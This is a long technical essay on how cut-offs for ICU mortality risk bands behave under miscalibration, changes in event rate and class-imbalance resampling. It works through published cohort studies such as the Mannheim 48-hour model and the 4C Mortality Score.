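With any score that ranks groups of patients correctly, lowering a cut-off lowers the death rate in the bands on both sides of it, and raising it raises both rates. When the cut-off is lowered, the patients who change bands go from being the sickest in the lower band to the least sick in the upper one. A hospital that moved its cut-off from the second position to the first would therefore see mortality fall in both bands, and might mistake this for better care.

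Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian who joked that people leaving Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. *Prognostic study of continuous variables* (Donadieu, Auclerc and colleagues, 2000) illustrates it with three equal groups whose survival is 80%, 50% and 20%, and then with 1,545 French children who had leukaemia. The children were sorted by white blood cell count at diagnosis, using two pairs of cut-offs (in thousands per cubic millimetre). The percentages for the children show how many were alive after five years without a relapse or treatment failure.

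| Risk category | Cut-offs at 5 and 50 | Cut-offs at 15 and 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 59% |
| Standard | 52% | 46% |
| High | 44% | 34% |
| All children | 52% | 52% |

Every category does better with the first pair of cut-offs, even though no child's outcome has changed. Leukaemia groups used many different cut-offs, so the same child could be low-risk in one country and high-risk in another. Donadieu and colleagues conclude that hospitals with different cut-offs can compare their overall results but not their results within a category. They also found that risk rose steadily with the cell count, so there was no natural cut-off. They recommend that everyone agree on the same arbitrary cut-offs, since doctors need categories to choose a treatment.

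Using the same cut-offs would not make bands fully comparable, because patients can be spread differently within them. If one hospital's 20% to 50% band contains 80 patients at a risk of 25% and 20 at a risk of 45%, its expected death rate is 29%. If another hospital has 20 patients at 25% and 80 at 45%, its expected rate is 41%. An ICU whose "moderate" band has a higher death rate than a published one may simply have more patients near the top of the band.

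Researchers often do not explain how they chose their risk bands. Mallett, Royston and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting performance of prognostic models in cancer*, examined 36 cancer models with risk groups. For 14 of them, the articles did not report how the groups were formed. For another 10, the researchers had used the outcomes in their own data to form the groups, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. Altman explains that trying every possible cut-off and keeping the one with the most impressive result partly selects for chance, and can make even a useless measurement look prognostic.

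Cut-offs set without looking at outcomes avoid this bias but are just as arbitrary. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, report no consensus on how many groups to form or where to divide them. They set cut-offs for a breast cancer model so that 16% of patients fell in the worst group, but in a second set of patients the same cut-offs put only 9% in that group. If a hospital sized its "critical" band to match its staffing, a change in its patients could alter the share in that band by just as much.

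### The cut-off a hospital really uses

A simple way to describe miscalibration is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

ln(odds of true risk) = a + b × ln(odds of predicted risk)

If a is 0 and b is 1, every predicted risk equals the true risk. If a is negative, the true odds are lower than b alone would imply. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

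The usual measures of calibration come from this equation. The calibration slope is b. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) defines the calibration intercept as the value of a when b is fixed at 1. This intercept shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average. If the slope is not 1, a published intercept of this kind cannot be used as a in the equation, because a would have a different value.

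As an example, let a be −0.4 and b be 0.7. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, report an intercept and slope of about this size for one version of a model that predicts death within 48 hours in a German ICU. A predicted risk of 60% means odds of 1.5, whose logarithm is 0.41. Multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting 0.4 gives −0.12, which is odds of 0.89 and a true risk of 47%. The same steps give the other rows:

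| Intended cut-off | True risk at which it acts | Predicted risk that would give the intended cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 7% |
| 30% | 27% | 35% |
| 60% | 47% | 76% |

This model's predictions match the true risk only at 21%. Predictions below 21% are too low, so the 10% cut-off misses patients whose true risk is between 10% and 13%. Those above 21% are too high, so the 60% cut-off includes patients whose true risk is as low as 47%. By the cost formula, a hospital that chose 60% would intend to accept 0.7 false positives for each true positive at the cut-off, but would actually get 1.1.

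The hospital could recalibrate the model or move its cut-offs to the values in the last column. It needs to know a and b for either option, and it cannot work them out from the AUROC.

### Right on average and wrong at the edges

A common check compares expected with actual deaths in each band. Suppose a "high" band from 30% to 60% contains 100 patients with a predicted risk of 32% and 100 with a predicted risk of 58%. The model predicts 32 + 58 = 90 deaths. If the true risks are 22% and 68%, about 22 + 68 = 90 patients die, and the band appears perfectly calibrated. Yet all 200 patients are in the wrong band, because the first 100 belong below 30% and the other 100 above 60%.

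Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure that would catch this. For any range of predicted risk, take the difference between actual and expected deaths, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the number of all patients, including those outside the range. The Cutoff Calibration Error is the largest value that any range gives:

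Cutoff Calibration Error = max over all ranges of |actual deaths − expected deaths in the range| / all patients

Strictly, the definition uses true averages, which a hospital can only estimate from its patients. Suppose the unit has 1,000 patients, and the 800 outside the band have correct predictions. The range from 30% to 60% gives zero, but a range around 32% gives 10/1,000, or 0.01, and so does a range around 58%. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore 0.01.

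The Cutoff Calibration Error limits how much miscalibration can worsen decisions. If a false positive carries a loss of t and a missed death a loss of 1 − t, the best cut-off for a calibrated model is t. Rossellini and colleagues prove that acting when predicted risk reaches t adds at most twice this error to the average loss per patient, compared with the best rule that respects the model's ranking. In the example, the limit is 0.02.

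The actual loss at a cut-off of 30% is smaller. Acting on the hundred patients at 32% produces 78 false positives at 0.3 each, for a loss of 23.4. Not acting would miss 22 deaths at 0.7 each, for a loss of 15.4. The avoidable loss is therefore 8 for the whole unit, or 0.008 per patient.

A low calibration error can hide large errors in small bands. The error can be 0.01 even when predictions are off by an average of 10 percentage points for a tenth of the patients, or by 50 points for a fiftieth. A "critical" band often holds few patients, so its predictions could be badly wrong without raising the overall error much. A model can also have a low error without being useful. If it gives every patient the unit's average risk, its error is zero, but it doesn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

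The expected calibration error, an older measure, averages the gap between predicted and true risk over every predicted value. It gives a stronger guarantee about decisions. But when predictions are continuous, hardly any two patients have the same predicted risk, so there is no observed death rate to compare each prediction with. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, note that no finite sample is enough to estimate this error in general.

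The other measure is the average distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model. It can be estimated, but it can be tiny even when a sharp cut-off leads to terrible decisions. An example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues shows this, although no real score would behave this way. Of 100 patients, 75 die, all with a predicted risk of 74%, and the 25 survivors all have a predicted risk of 76%. Every prediction is within one point of the overall death rate, yet a cut-off of 75% selects all the survivors and none of the patients who die. The Cutoff Calibration Error, by contrast, is about 0.2.

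### Two ways to recalibrate

Isotonic regression recalibrates a model by fitting a series of steps that never go down. Suppose four groups of 100 patients have predicted risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 8, 25, 19 and 45 of them die. The death rate falls from the second group to the third, so the method pools those two groups, and the new predictions are 8%, 22%, 22% and 45%.

Within each step, the new prediction equals the observed death rate, so expected and actual deaths match. They also match across any range of new predictions, because every such range consists of whole steps. The Cutoff Calibration Error is therefore zero among the patients used for the fit. Among new patients from the same population, only chance variation remains, and Rossellini and colleagues prove that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of patients in the fit.

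Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve with an intercept and a slope, much like the equation with a and b. If true risk stays flat up to a prediction of 30% and then climbs steeply, no choice of intercept and slope can reproduce that pattern. Rossellini and colleagues give an example with four equally common predictions (0%, 25%, 50% and 100%) in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data. They also describe a modified version with the same guarantee as isotonic regression.

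That guarantee is too loose to settle the choice for a hospital. With 10,000 patients, it bounds the error after isotonic regression below 0.35, with 95% probability. In a unit where 20% of patients die, predicting that nobody will die has an error of only 0.20. Real errors are probably far smaller than the bound, which has to hold for every possible population. With few deaths, Platt scaling may still do better, because it estimates only two numbers. Gopalan and colleagues prove related guarantees for isotonic regression and for a simpler method that sorts patients into groups of equal size and assigns each group its observed death rate.

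### When the event rate changes

Consider a cut-off with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If these stay the same, the positive predictive value drops sharply as deaths become rarer. Per 1,000 patients:

| Event rate | Deaths above the cut-off | Survivors above the cut-off | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

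When the event rate is 20%, two out of three patients above the cut-off die, but when it is 5%, more than two out of three survive. The last row is closer to the situation of a model such as APRICOT-M, which predicts death in the next four hours.

Predicted risks can be adjusted in the same way, using Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of death are the odds for the whole population multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's measurements. If only the population odds change, the correction replaces the old ones with the new:

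new odds = predicted odds × (odds of death in the new unit / odds of death in the old unit)

Suppose a model was developed in a unit where 20% of patients died (odds of 0.25) and is used in one where 5% die (odds of 0.053). The correction multiplies all predicted odds by 0.21, so a predicted risk of 40% becomes 12%. In the miscalibration equation, this corresponds to a = −1.56 and b = 1.

Both the table and the correction assume that patients who die look the same in the two units, that survivors do too, and that only the proportions of the two groups may differ. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this assumption suits diagnosis better than prognosis. In diagnosis, the model predicts a cause, such as a heart attack, from its effects, such as chest pain. A heart attack produces much the same symptoms whether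 it is common or rare, so sensitivity and specificity should stay about the same when the event rate changes, but calibration does not.

A mortality score predicts a future outcome from a patient's present condition. If a second unit has fewer deaths because its patients are younger and less ill, a patient with a given age and set of measurements may have the same risk in both units. In that case, the score's calibration carries over to the second unit, but its sensitivity and specificity do not.

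A unit with 100 patients in each of the three groups, whose death rates are 5%, 20% and 50%, has an overall death rate of 25%. A cut-off just below 50% has a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 78% and a positive predictive value of 50%. A second unit has 240, 40 and 20 patients in the same groups and an overall death rate of 10%. The same cut-off there has a sensitivity of only 33% and a specificity of 96%, but its positive predictive value is still 50%. Assuming that sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same would give a positive predictive value of 25%. Applying the event-rate correction would therefore make correct predictions wrong.

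The evidence for this distinction is thin. Van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 tests of 342 cardiovascular models on new patients. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, and the data contained no measure of calibration, so the reanalysis could not test what the theory predicts about calibration. Real models also mix causes and effects of the outcome among their predictors, and calibration can fail when units differ in something the model leaves out. The excess deaths that SAPS 3 failed to predict in Central and South America could be an example.

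Before correcting a model's predictions, a hospital can do a rough check by comparing its death rate with the mean predicted risk. If 5% of its patients die and the mean predicted risk is also about 5%, the predictions already reflect the lower death rate. If the mean predicted risk is 20%, the predictions are too high for this hospital. The correction is still only a first guess, because the excess may vary with the level of risk.

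### Models trained on as many deaths as survivors

The event-rate correction is most clearly useful when a developer has deliberately changed the event rate. Machine-learning developers often train models on data in which half of the patients die, although far fewer do in reality. Random undersampling removes survivors until the groups are equal, random oversampling duplicates patients who died, and SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) creates artificial ones by interpolating between real patients who died.

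Developers do this because a model trained on data in which deaths are rare seems to miss them. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated an event rate of 1% and used a cut-off of 50%, the typical model identified none of the events. The cut-off was the problem, because very few patients have a risk as high as 50% when the event happens to only 1 in 100.

In balanced data the odds of death are 1, so multiplying the odds of the model's output by the real odds of death gives the true odds. Where real mortality is 10%, the real odds are 1/9. An output of 0.9 means odds of 9, which gives corrected odds of 1, or a risk of 50%. An output of 0.7 becomes a risk of 21%, and an output of 0.5 becomes 10%. Using the default cut-off of 0.5 on a model trained on balanced data therefore puts the cut-off at the event rate, as maximising the Youden index does.

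van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested balancing with logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, with 2,000 runs of each. It never improved the typical AUROC, and it made the predicted risks much too high. They found the same in data on ovarian tumours, where moving the cut-off of the unbalanced model gave a similar sensitivity and specificity. If the correction is right, the calibration intercept after balancing should be the logarithm of the real odds of the event. The table compares this value with the measured intercepts, including those that Andersen and colleagues found in the German ICU.

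| Data and method | Event rate | Expected intercept | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all three methods | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Simulation, all three methods | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation, all three methods | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours, all three methods | 20% | −1.39 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| German ICU, undersampling | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 |
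| German ICU, oversampling | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 |
| German ICU, SMOTE | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.36 |

The formula works well for logistic regression and for undersampling, but fails in the last two rows. The ICU model used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and can learn duplicated patients individually. That may be why oversampling shifted its predictions less. SMOTE also changes what patients who die look like in the data, because the patients it invents differ slightly from real ones. This is why Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction repairs undersampling but not SMOTE.

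Knowing that a developer balanced the data is not enough to correct the output. For the oversampled ICU model, the formula would divide the odds by 21, but the measured intercept suggests dividing them by about 2.5, so the corrected risks would be far too low.

Other studies agree that balancing raises predicted risks, but they disagree about how easily recalibration can correct the problem. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated six kinds of model in 18 scenarios. Models trained on the original data were, on average, at least as well calibrated as balanced ones. Recalibration did not always correct the balanced models, but it adjusted only the intercept, not the slope. Liu reports that full Platt scaling and isotonic regression each removed the miscalibration on five public datasets.

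Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction for models trained after random undersampling or oversampling. In simulations and in data from a stroke trial, it generally improved calibration without reducing discrimination. The miscalibration caused by balancing can therefore be corrected, but this is not a reason to balance the data.

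The only such reason would be better discrimination, and the clinical evidence that balancing improves it is weak. Across ten datasets with more than 600,000 patients, Andersen and colleagues found that balancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01. In the German ICU, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.88 with all three methods. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study of 1,566 models on four health databases in which random oversampling and undersampling generally did not improve the AUROC and made the predicted risks too high.

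Resampling does sometimes improve discrimination. Undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 when Andersen and colleagues predicted low blood sugar in ICU patients, and Carriero and colleagues saw small gains for two kinds of model. Liu judges that SMOTE's gains in discrimination typically outweigh its harm to calibration, which was an average error of about one percentage point. For a hospital with fixed cut-offs on predicted risk, SMOTE is worthwhile only if the model is recalibrated afterwards, because the error near a cut-off can be large even when the average error is small.

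Balancing also affects models meant for ICU and other hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues built 30 models to predict death within 90 days of ICU admission, and every model that used balancing overestimated the risk. Their data came from a Boston hospital where 17% of patients died. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, reports calibration intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91 after what it describes as aggressive correction. With a slope of 1, an intercept of −1.91 would mean that a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 13%. Only 13 patients in the test data died, so the exact values are very uncertain.

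### The size of the errors in practice

Theory cannot show how large these errors are in real ICUs. The values of a and b, the spread of patients within each band and the reasons for a different death rate must come from data. The German model had an intercept of −0.05 and a slope of 0.87 when trained without balancing. Those figures come from the hospital that supplied the training data, and another hospital could get quite different ones.

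Measuring the error at a cut-off takes many patients. To estimate a true risk of about 30% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 900 patients whose predictions are close to that cut-off. A small unit could take years to collect them, and its patients and treatments may change in the meantime.

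## What cohort studies show about published bands

A small unit that cannot measure the error at its own cut-offs may prefer to adopt another team's published bands. Few of these bands are based on a judgement about harm. Researchers have mostly set the cut-offs by maximising a statistic, dividing up a distribution of scores or picking round numbers, and then counted the deaths in each band.

### Two cut-offs from Mannheim

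Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, built a model using 9,786 ICU stays at a German university hospital. After every 24 hours in the unit, it estimates the risk that the patient will die there within the next 48 hours. They trained it on half of the stays, and it had an AUROC of 0.886 on the other half. Across both halves, 4.5% of patient-days were followed by death within 48 hours.

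The study used two cut-offs to define three bands. The lower cut-off, 2.1%, had the highest Youden index, and the upper, 20%, had the highest F1 score. The study then applied the same model and cut-offs to MIMIC-IV, a public database of ICU patients at a Boston hospital. The death rates in this table for the intermediate band and for all days were calculated from the published predictive values.

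| Band | Mannheim: share of 30,171 test days | Mannheim: death within 48 hours | Boston: share of 39,259 days | Boston: death within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 2.1%) | 71.0% | 0.9% | 76.4% | 0.9% |
| Intermediate | 24.6% | 8% | 20.3% | 6% |
| High (20% or more) | 4.5% | 45.2% | 3.3% | 32.0% |
| All days | 100% | 4.6% | 100% | 3.1% |

If the Mannheim unit raised an alarm for both the intermediate and high bands, ten beds would produce 2.9 alarms a day. These would catch 85.7% of the days that precede a death, but death would follow only 13.7% of the alarms. Alarms for the high band alone would come once every two days and catch 43.7% of those days. Britsch and colleagues found 2.9 alarms a day unacceptable and 43.7% sensitivity too low, so they kept both cut-offs. On an average day, two or three patients would fall in the intermediate band, and for them they suggest only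 "additional evaluation".

The published upper cut-off of 20% is close to the theoretical value, which is half the F1 score. A positive predictive value of 45.2% and a sensitivity of 43.7% give an F1 score of 0.44, so the theoretical cut-off is 22%. The published lower cut-off of 2.1% is less than half the theoretical value. For a calibrated model, the Youden index should be highest at the event rate, which is 4.5%.

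The gap changes what the cut-off implies about harm. If the predicted risks are accurate, a cut-off of 2.1% implies that one missed death is as bad as 47 false alarms. But at an event rate of 4.5%, the Youden index counts a missed death as 21 false alarms. The two figures would agree if days with a predicted risk of 2.1% had an actual risk of about 4.5%. Britsch and colleagues say the index weights both kinds of error equally, the same mistake Smits found in Youden's own paper. The upper cut-off implies 4 false alarms per missed death. A higher cut-off would be reasonable for a more burdensome action, but neither band has a specified action, so nobody can say whether 47, 21 or 4 is right.

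The Boston data suggest that the low predictions were too low. Britsch and colleagues report results at 2.1% and at 1.8%, the cut-off with the best Youden index in Boston. Comparing the two sets of results shows that roughly 990 days had predicted risks between these values, and that death followed about 36 of them, or 3.6%. Some of this excess could be chance, because 1.8% was the best cut-off in the same data. A similar error in Mannheim would explain the gap there. Britsch and colleagues judged the calibration excellent, but an error of two percentage points is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

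In the high band, Boston's predicted risks were probably too high. The death rate in that band was 45.2% in Mannheim and 32.0% in Boston. Boston's lower event rate does not explain this difference by itself, because with calibrated predictions the death rate in a band depends only on the risks of the patients in it. Either the risks on Boston's high-risk days were closer to 20%, or the predictions overestimated them. Sensitivity was also lower in Boston, at 34.6% compared with 43.7% in Mannheim.

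Britsch and colleagues chose both cut-offs on the test half and then tested them on the same days, which tends to overstate performance. The bias is probably small, because about 1,400 of the test days preceded a death. The Boston figures don't have this bias, so they are the better guide to what another hospital should expect. They support the low band more than the high one.

Being in the low band does not establish that a patient can safely leave intensive care. Britsch and colleagues suggest that very low risk might identify patients who would benefit from a shorter stay. But the 0.9% death rate is for patients who were receiving intensive care, and it could be higher on a ward. The study also excluded 6,001 of 16,268 stays for lasting less than 24 hours, so the data leave out many patients whom doctors discharged quickly.

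A band for the next 48 hours is also a poor summary of a whole stay. About two thirds of patients never left the band they started in. Among those who stayed in the intermediate band throughout, 32.6% died in the ICU, four times the 48-hour rate for that band. ICU mortality was 1.0% for patients always in the low band and 88.8% for those always in the high band. Doctors can identify these groups only once the stay is over, so the 88.8% does not apply to a patient who has just entered the high band.

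### Score distributions and round numbers

Weng, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a score to predict mortality in ICU patients*, divided their score into four bands based on the distribution of scores, but did not explain which feature of the distribution determined the edges. The score, POSMI (Prediction of Sepsis Mortality in ICU), gives patients with sepsis up to 25 points for age, vital signs, laboratory results, mechanical ventilation, liver failure and metastatic cancer. They built it on 4,236 patients from the American Midwest, then tested it in two other American regions and in Wenzhou, China. Each cell of the table gives predicted and then observed ICU mortality.

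| Band | Midwest | West | South | Wenzhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 6 points) | 1.3% / 1.2% | 1.8% / 1.8% | 1.4% / 1.3% | 2.4% / 2.4% |
| Moderate (over 6 to 10) | 6.1% / 6.3% | 7.3% / 7.3% | 6.4% / 6.5% | 8.2% / 8.2% |
| High (over 10 to 15) | 22.7% / 23.3% | 25.0% / 26.2% | 27.6% / 28.3% | 22.7% / 23.4% |
| Very high (over 15) | 66.8% / 66.9% | 66.3% / 66.7% | 58.6% / 59.0% | 60.0% / 60.4% |

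The predicted risks seem to match the observed rates too closely. The low band covers the same points in both cohorts, but its predicted risk is 1.3% in the Midwest and 2.4% in Wenzhou. A single equation can produce that difference only if patients are spread differently within the band, which would hardly explain such a close match in every cohort. Weng and colleagues more likely refitted the link between points and risk in each cohort, in which case the match shows only that the equation fits the data used to fit it.

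The observed rates are better evidence, and they are fairly stable. Mortality in the very high band ranges from 59% to 67%, and the bands rank in the same order in every cohort. But this was a weak test because the cohorts were similar. The three American cohorts come from one database, overall ICU mortality was between 12% and 15% in every cohort, and even the median weight in Wenzhou (76.9 kg) was almost the same as in the Midwest (77.1 kg). Weng and colleagues suggest using the bands to select patients for trials, but do not link any band to a treatment.

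Round numbers are another common choice. In *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, Miguel-Medina, Góngora Alonso and colleagues (2026) predict death within 30 days of cardiac surgery at a Spanish hospital. They call a predicted risk below 5% low, 5% to 15% intermediate and above 15% high. In the low band, 3 of 240 patients died (1.3%), compared with 8 of 60 in the intermediate band (13.3%) and 15 of 25 in the high band (60%). They used the cut-off that best balanced missed deaths and false alarms "as a reference", but they do not explain how it led to 5% and 15%.

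The high band has only 25 patients, so its true death rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 79%. The counts are also inconsistent, since the bands contain 26 deaths in total but a table of correct and incorrect predictions for the same 325 patients contains only 16. A more basic problem is that Miguel-Medina and colleagues offer the model for assessment before surgery, although its inputs include complications after surgery. A surgeon deciding whether to operate cannot know these, and so cannot reproduce the published bands.

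Shimauchi, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of prediction models for ICU-level intervention*, studied 533 patients on the general wards of a Tokyo hospital for whom staff had called the medical emergency team. Within 24 hours, 56.8% started a treatment such as ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure, and 27.6% died within 14 days. Shimauchi and colleagues plotted the two predicted risks against each other and drew lines at 30% for treatment and 20% for death. They call the lines "illustrative" and warn against reading them as validated decision thresholds. The lines still divide the graph into four groups, which a hospital could easily mistake for a triage scheme. Acting on the 20% line would mean accepting four false alarms for each death.

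### A separate cut-off for each diagnosis

ICU patients with different diagnoses have very different death rates, which raises the question of whether they should share a cut-off. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2025) covers 50,380 patients in 17 diagnosis groups from the eICU Collaborative Research Database (eICU-CRD), which holds data from more than 200 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Hospital mortality ranged from 1.7% after coronary bypass surgery to 22.1% after cardiac arrest.

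For four of the groups, Xu and colleagues compared three cut-offs: 50%, the group's own event rate, and the value with the best Youden index. The table shows the results for sepsis, where 16% of patients died. The model was trained on all diagnoses and then adjusted to sepsis. The last two columns were calculated from the reported sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Patients above the cut-off | Positive predictive value |
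|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 11% | 64% |
| Event rate | 70% | 26% | 43% |
| Best Youden index | 77% | 32% | 39% |

Xu and colleagues recommend the Youden cut-off over 50%, mainly because it gives the highest balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the cut-off with the best Youden index has the highest balanced accuracy by definition. In the table, the Youden cut-off identifies many more of the deaths than the 50% cut-off does, but it also places nearly three times as many patients above the line. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to those patients.

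The study's F1 scores do not help in choosing a cut-off, because they appear to measure how well the model identifies survivors rather than deaths. They reach 0.96 at a cut-off of 50%, where sensitivity is only 24%. With that sensitivity, the F1 score for deaths must be below 0.4.

The best Youden cut-offs were fairly close to the death rate in each group, as theory predicts. A hospital that adopted them would treat one missed death as equivalent to about 58 false alarms after bypass surgery but only 3.5 after cardiac arrest. It would label a bypass patient with a predicted risk of 3% "high-risk", but not a cardiac arrest patient with a predicted risk of 20%. If the label prompts the same visit from a senior doctor in both groups, the doctor would see the bypass patient, who is less likely to die. Separate cut-offs could be justified if the visit prevented a larger share of deaths after bypass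 surgery, but that would require evidence about the visit's effect, which death rates do not provide.

### Calibration in new hospitals

In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) trained a neural network on data from one hospital (MIMIC-IV) to predict death in hospital for patients still in the ICU after 48 hours. They tested it on 54,696 patients from 205 hospitals in eICU-CRD. Hospital mortality was similar in the two databases, at 13.4% in MIMIC-IV and 11.9% in eICU-CRD.

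The network had been trained on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so its raw predictions were much too high. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), was 0.174 in eICU-CRD. Lower is better, and giving every patient the average risk scored 0.105.

Uddin and colleagues recalibrated the network by Platt scaling on Boston patients. The calibration slope was then between 0.90 and 0.98 in other Boston patients, including more recent ones. In eICU-CRD, the Brier score improved to 0.088 and the calibration intercept was −0.08, so the predictions were nearly right on average, but the slope was 0.72, which means they were too extreme.

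A model predicts that one patient has a 60% risk of death and another has a 10% risk, so the first patient's predicted odds of death are 13.5 times the second's. If the calibration slope is 0.72, the true ratio is 13.5 to the power 0.72, or 6.5. If the 10% prediction is correct, the patient predicted at 60% has a true risk of 42%. A hospital whose "critical" band starts at 60% would therefore include many patients whose true risk is below 60%, even if its total expected deaths matched the number observed.

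Uddin and colleagues compared the neural network with gradient boosting, the method Britsch and colleagues used. Gradient boosting ranked patients slightly better, and its calibration slope in eICU-CRD was better, at 0.84, but its intercept was −0.40, so it overestimated risk on average. Neither model was ready for fixed cut-offs in the new hospitals, and Uddin and colleagues call for local recalibration before any use.

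Selecting a fixed share of patients avoids the need for a calibrated cut-off but does not keep the death rate constant. Of the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risks, 62% to 67% died in the Boston test sets and 48% in eICU-CRD. Incomplete records may be part of the reason. More than a third of the eICU-CRD patients had no recorded Glasgow Coma Scale score (a measure of consciousness), and the network's AUROC was 0.78 for them and 0.85 for the others. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the missing score is not the only possible cause.

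Older scores have the same problem, including SAPS 2 in the German intermediate care unit and the global SAPS 3 equation in Central and South America. APACHE IVa was designed for American ICUs, but even in the American eICU-CRD database its Brier score was only modestly better than that from assigning every patient the average risk (0.097 versus 0.106).

### The bands of the 4C Mortality Score

The most thoroughly tested bands come from hospital wards during the COVID-19 pandemic. Knight, Ho and colleagues developed the 4C Mortality Score on 35,463 British inpatients, most of whom were not in intensive care (*Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, 2020). The score totals up to 21 points, based on eight facts known at admission, such as age, breathing rate and blood oxygen.

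Knight and colleagues planned three groups, with mortality below 2%, from 2% to 14.9%, and 15% or more, because scores for pneumonia used similar limits. They then split the top group at a score of 15 points and reported four groups. The table gives in-hospital mortality for these four bands in the original British data, in 22,361 later British patients, and in three other countries where other teams applied them. The figures for those countries come from *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* (959 patients in Ontario), *External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* (527 in a Swiss hospital) and *Clinical Utility of 4C Mortality Scores among Japanese COVID-19 Patients* (206 in Japan).

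| Band | UK, original | UK, later | Ontario | Switzerland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0 to 3 points) | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Intermediate (4 to 8) | 9.1% | 9.9% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| High (9 to 14) | 34.9% | 31.4% | 27.2% | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Very high (15 or more) | 66.2% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 50% |
| All patients | 32.2% | 30.1% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

Mortality rises from the low band to the very high band in every country, but the same label stands for different risks. Patients in the "high" band were less than half as likely to die in Japan as in Britain. The Swiss hospital had younger patients with fewer chronic illnesses, but this does not fully explain its low mortality, because the score already accounts for both. If the Swiss patients in each band had died at the same rate as the later British patients, about 106 of the 527 would have died, instead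 of 55. The Swiss patients may have been at lower risk within each band, or they may have received better treatment. The 66.7% mortality in the top band comes from only nine patients.

Changes over time could have affected the risk in each band as much as differences between places did. *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* found that in Colombia the score overestimated risk at intermediate and high values and underestimated it at low ones. It suggests that changes in treatment and vaccination could explain this, since the score was developed before corticosteroids were in routine use.

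Yet the score's calibration held up in Britain's second wave. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* covers 76,588 patients admitted between August 2020 and February 2021. Mortality had fallen to 17.4%, but the calibration slope was 1.09 and the intercept 0.12, both close to ideal, because the predicted risks had fallen too. Adjusting them for the lower event rate would have wrongly reduced a roughly correct risk of 31% to 17%. Van Amsterdam's theory predicts this pattern when a prognostic score is applied to a less severely ill population, but the Swiss result shows that a hospital cannot assume calibration will hold.

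The actions recommended for each band are less well founded than the death rates. *Fully independent validation of eleven prognostic scores* describes the bands as apparently arbitrary. The recommended actions are care in the community for the low band, monitoring on a ward for the intermediate band, and prompt treatment with early escalation to critical care, if appropriate, for the two upper bands. Because there were only three actions, the paper replaced the four bands with three categories of estimated risk suited to its own patients.

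That fits the rule that a band needs its own action, but in the later British data, 71% of patients met the cut-off of at least 9 points. No hospital could escalate that many to critical care, so "if appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the doctor. The cut-off at 3 points is more useful for deciding on discharge, although it applied to only 7% of patients, all of whom were in hospital when their death or survival was recorded.

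### From SOFA to SOFA-2

A score can also change while its name and scale stay almost the same. Hospitals have years of experience with cut-offs on the old SOFA, and the SOFA tiers in rationing plans depend on those cut-offs. SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems but changes the scoring for several of them. In the study that introduced it, SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the old score.

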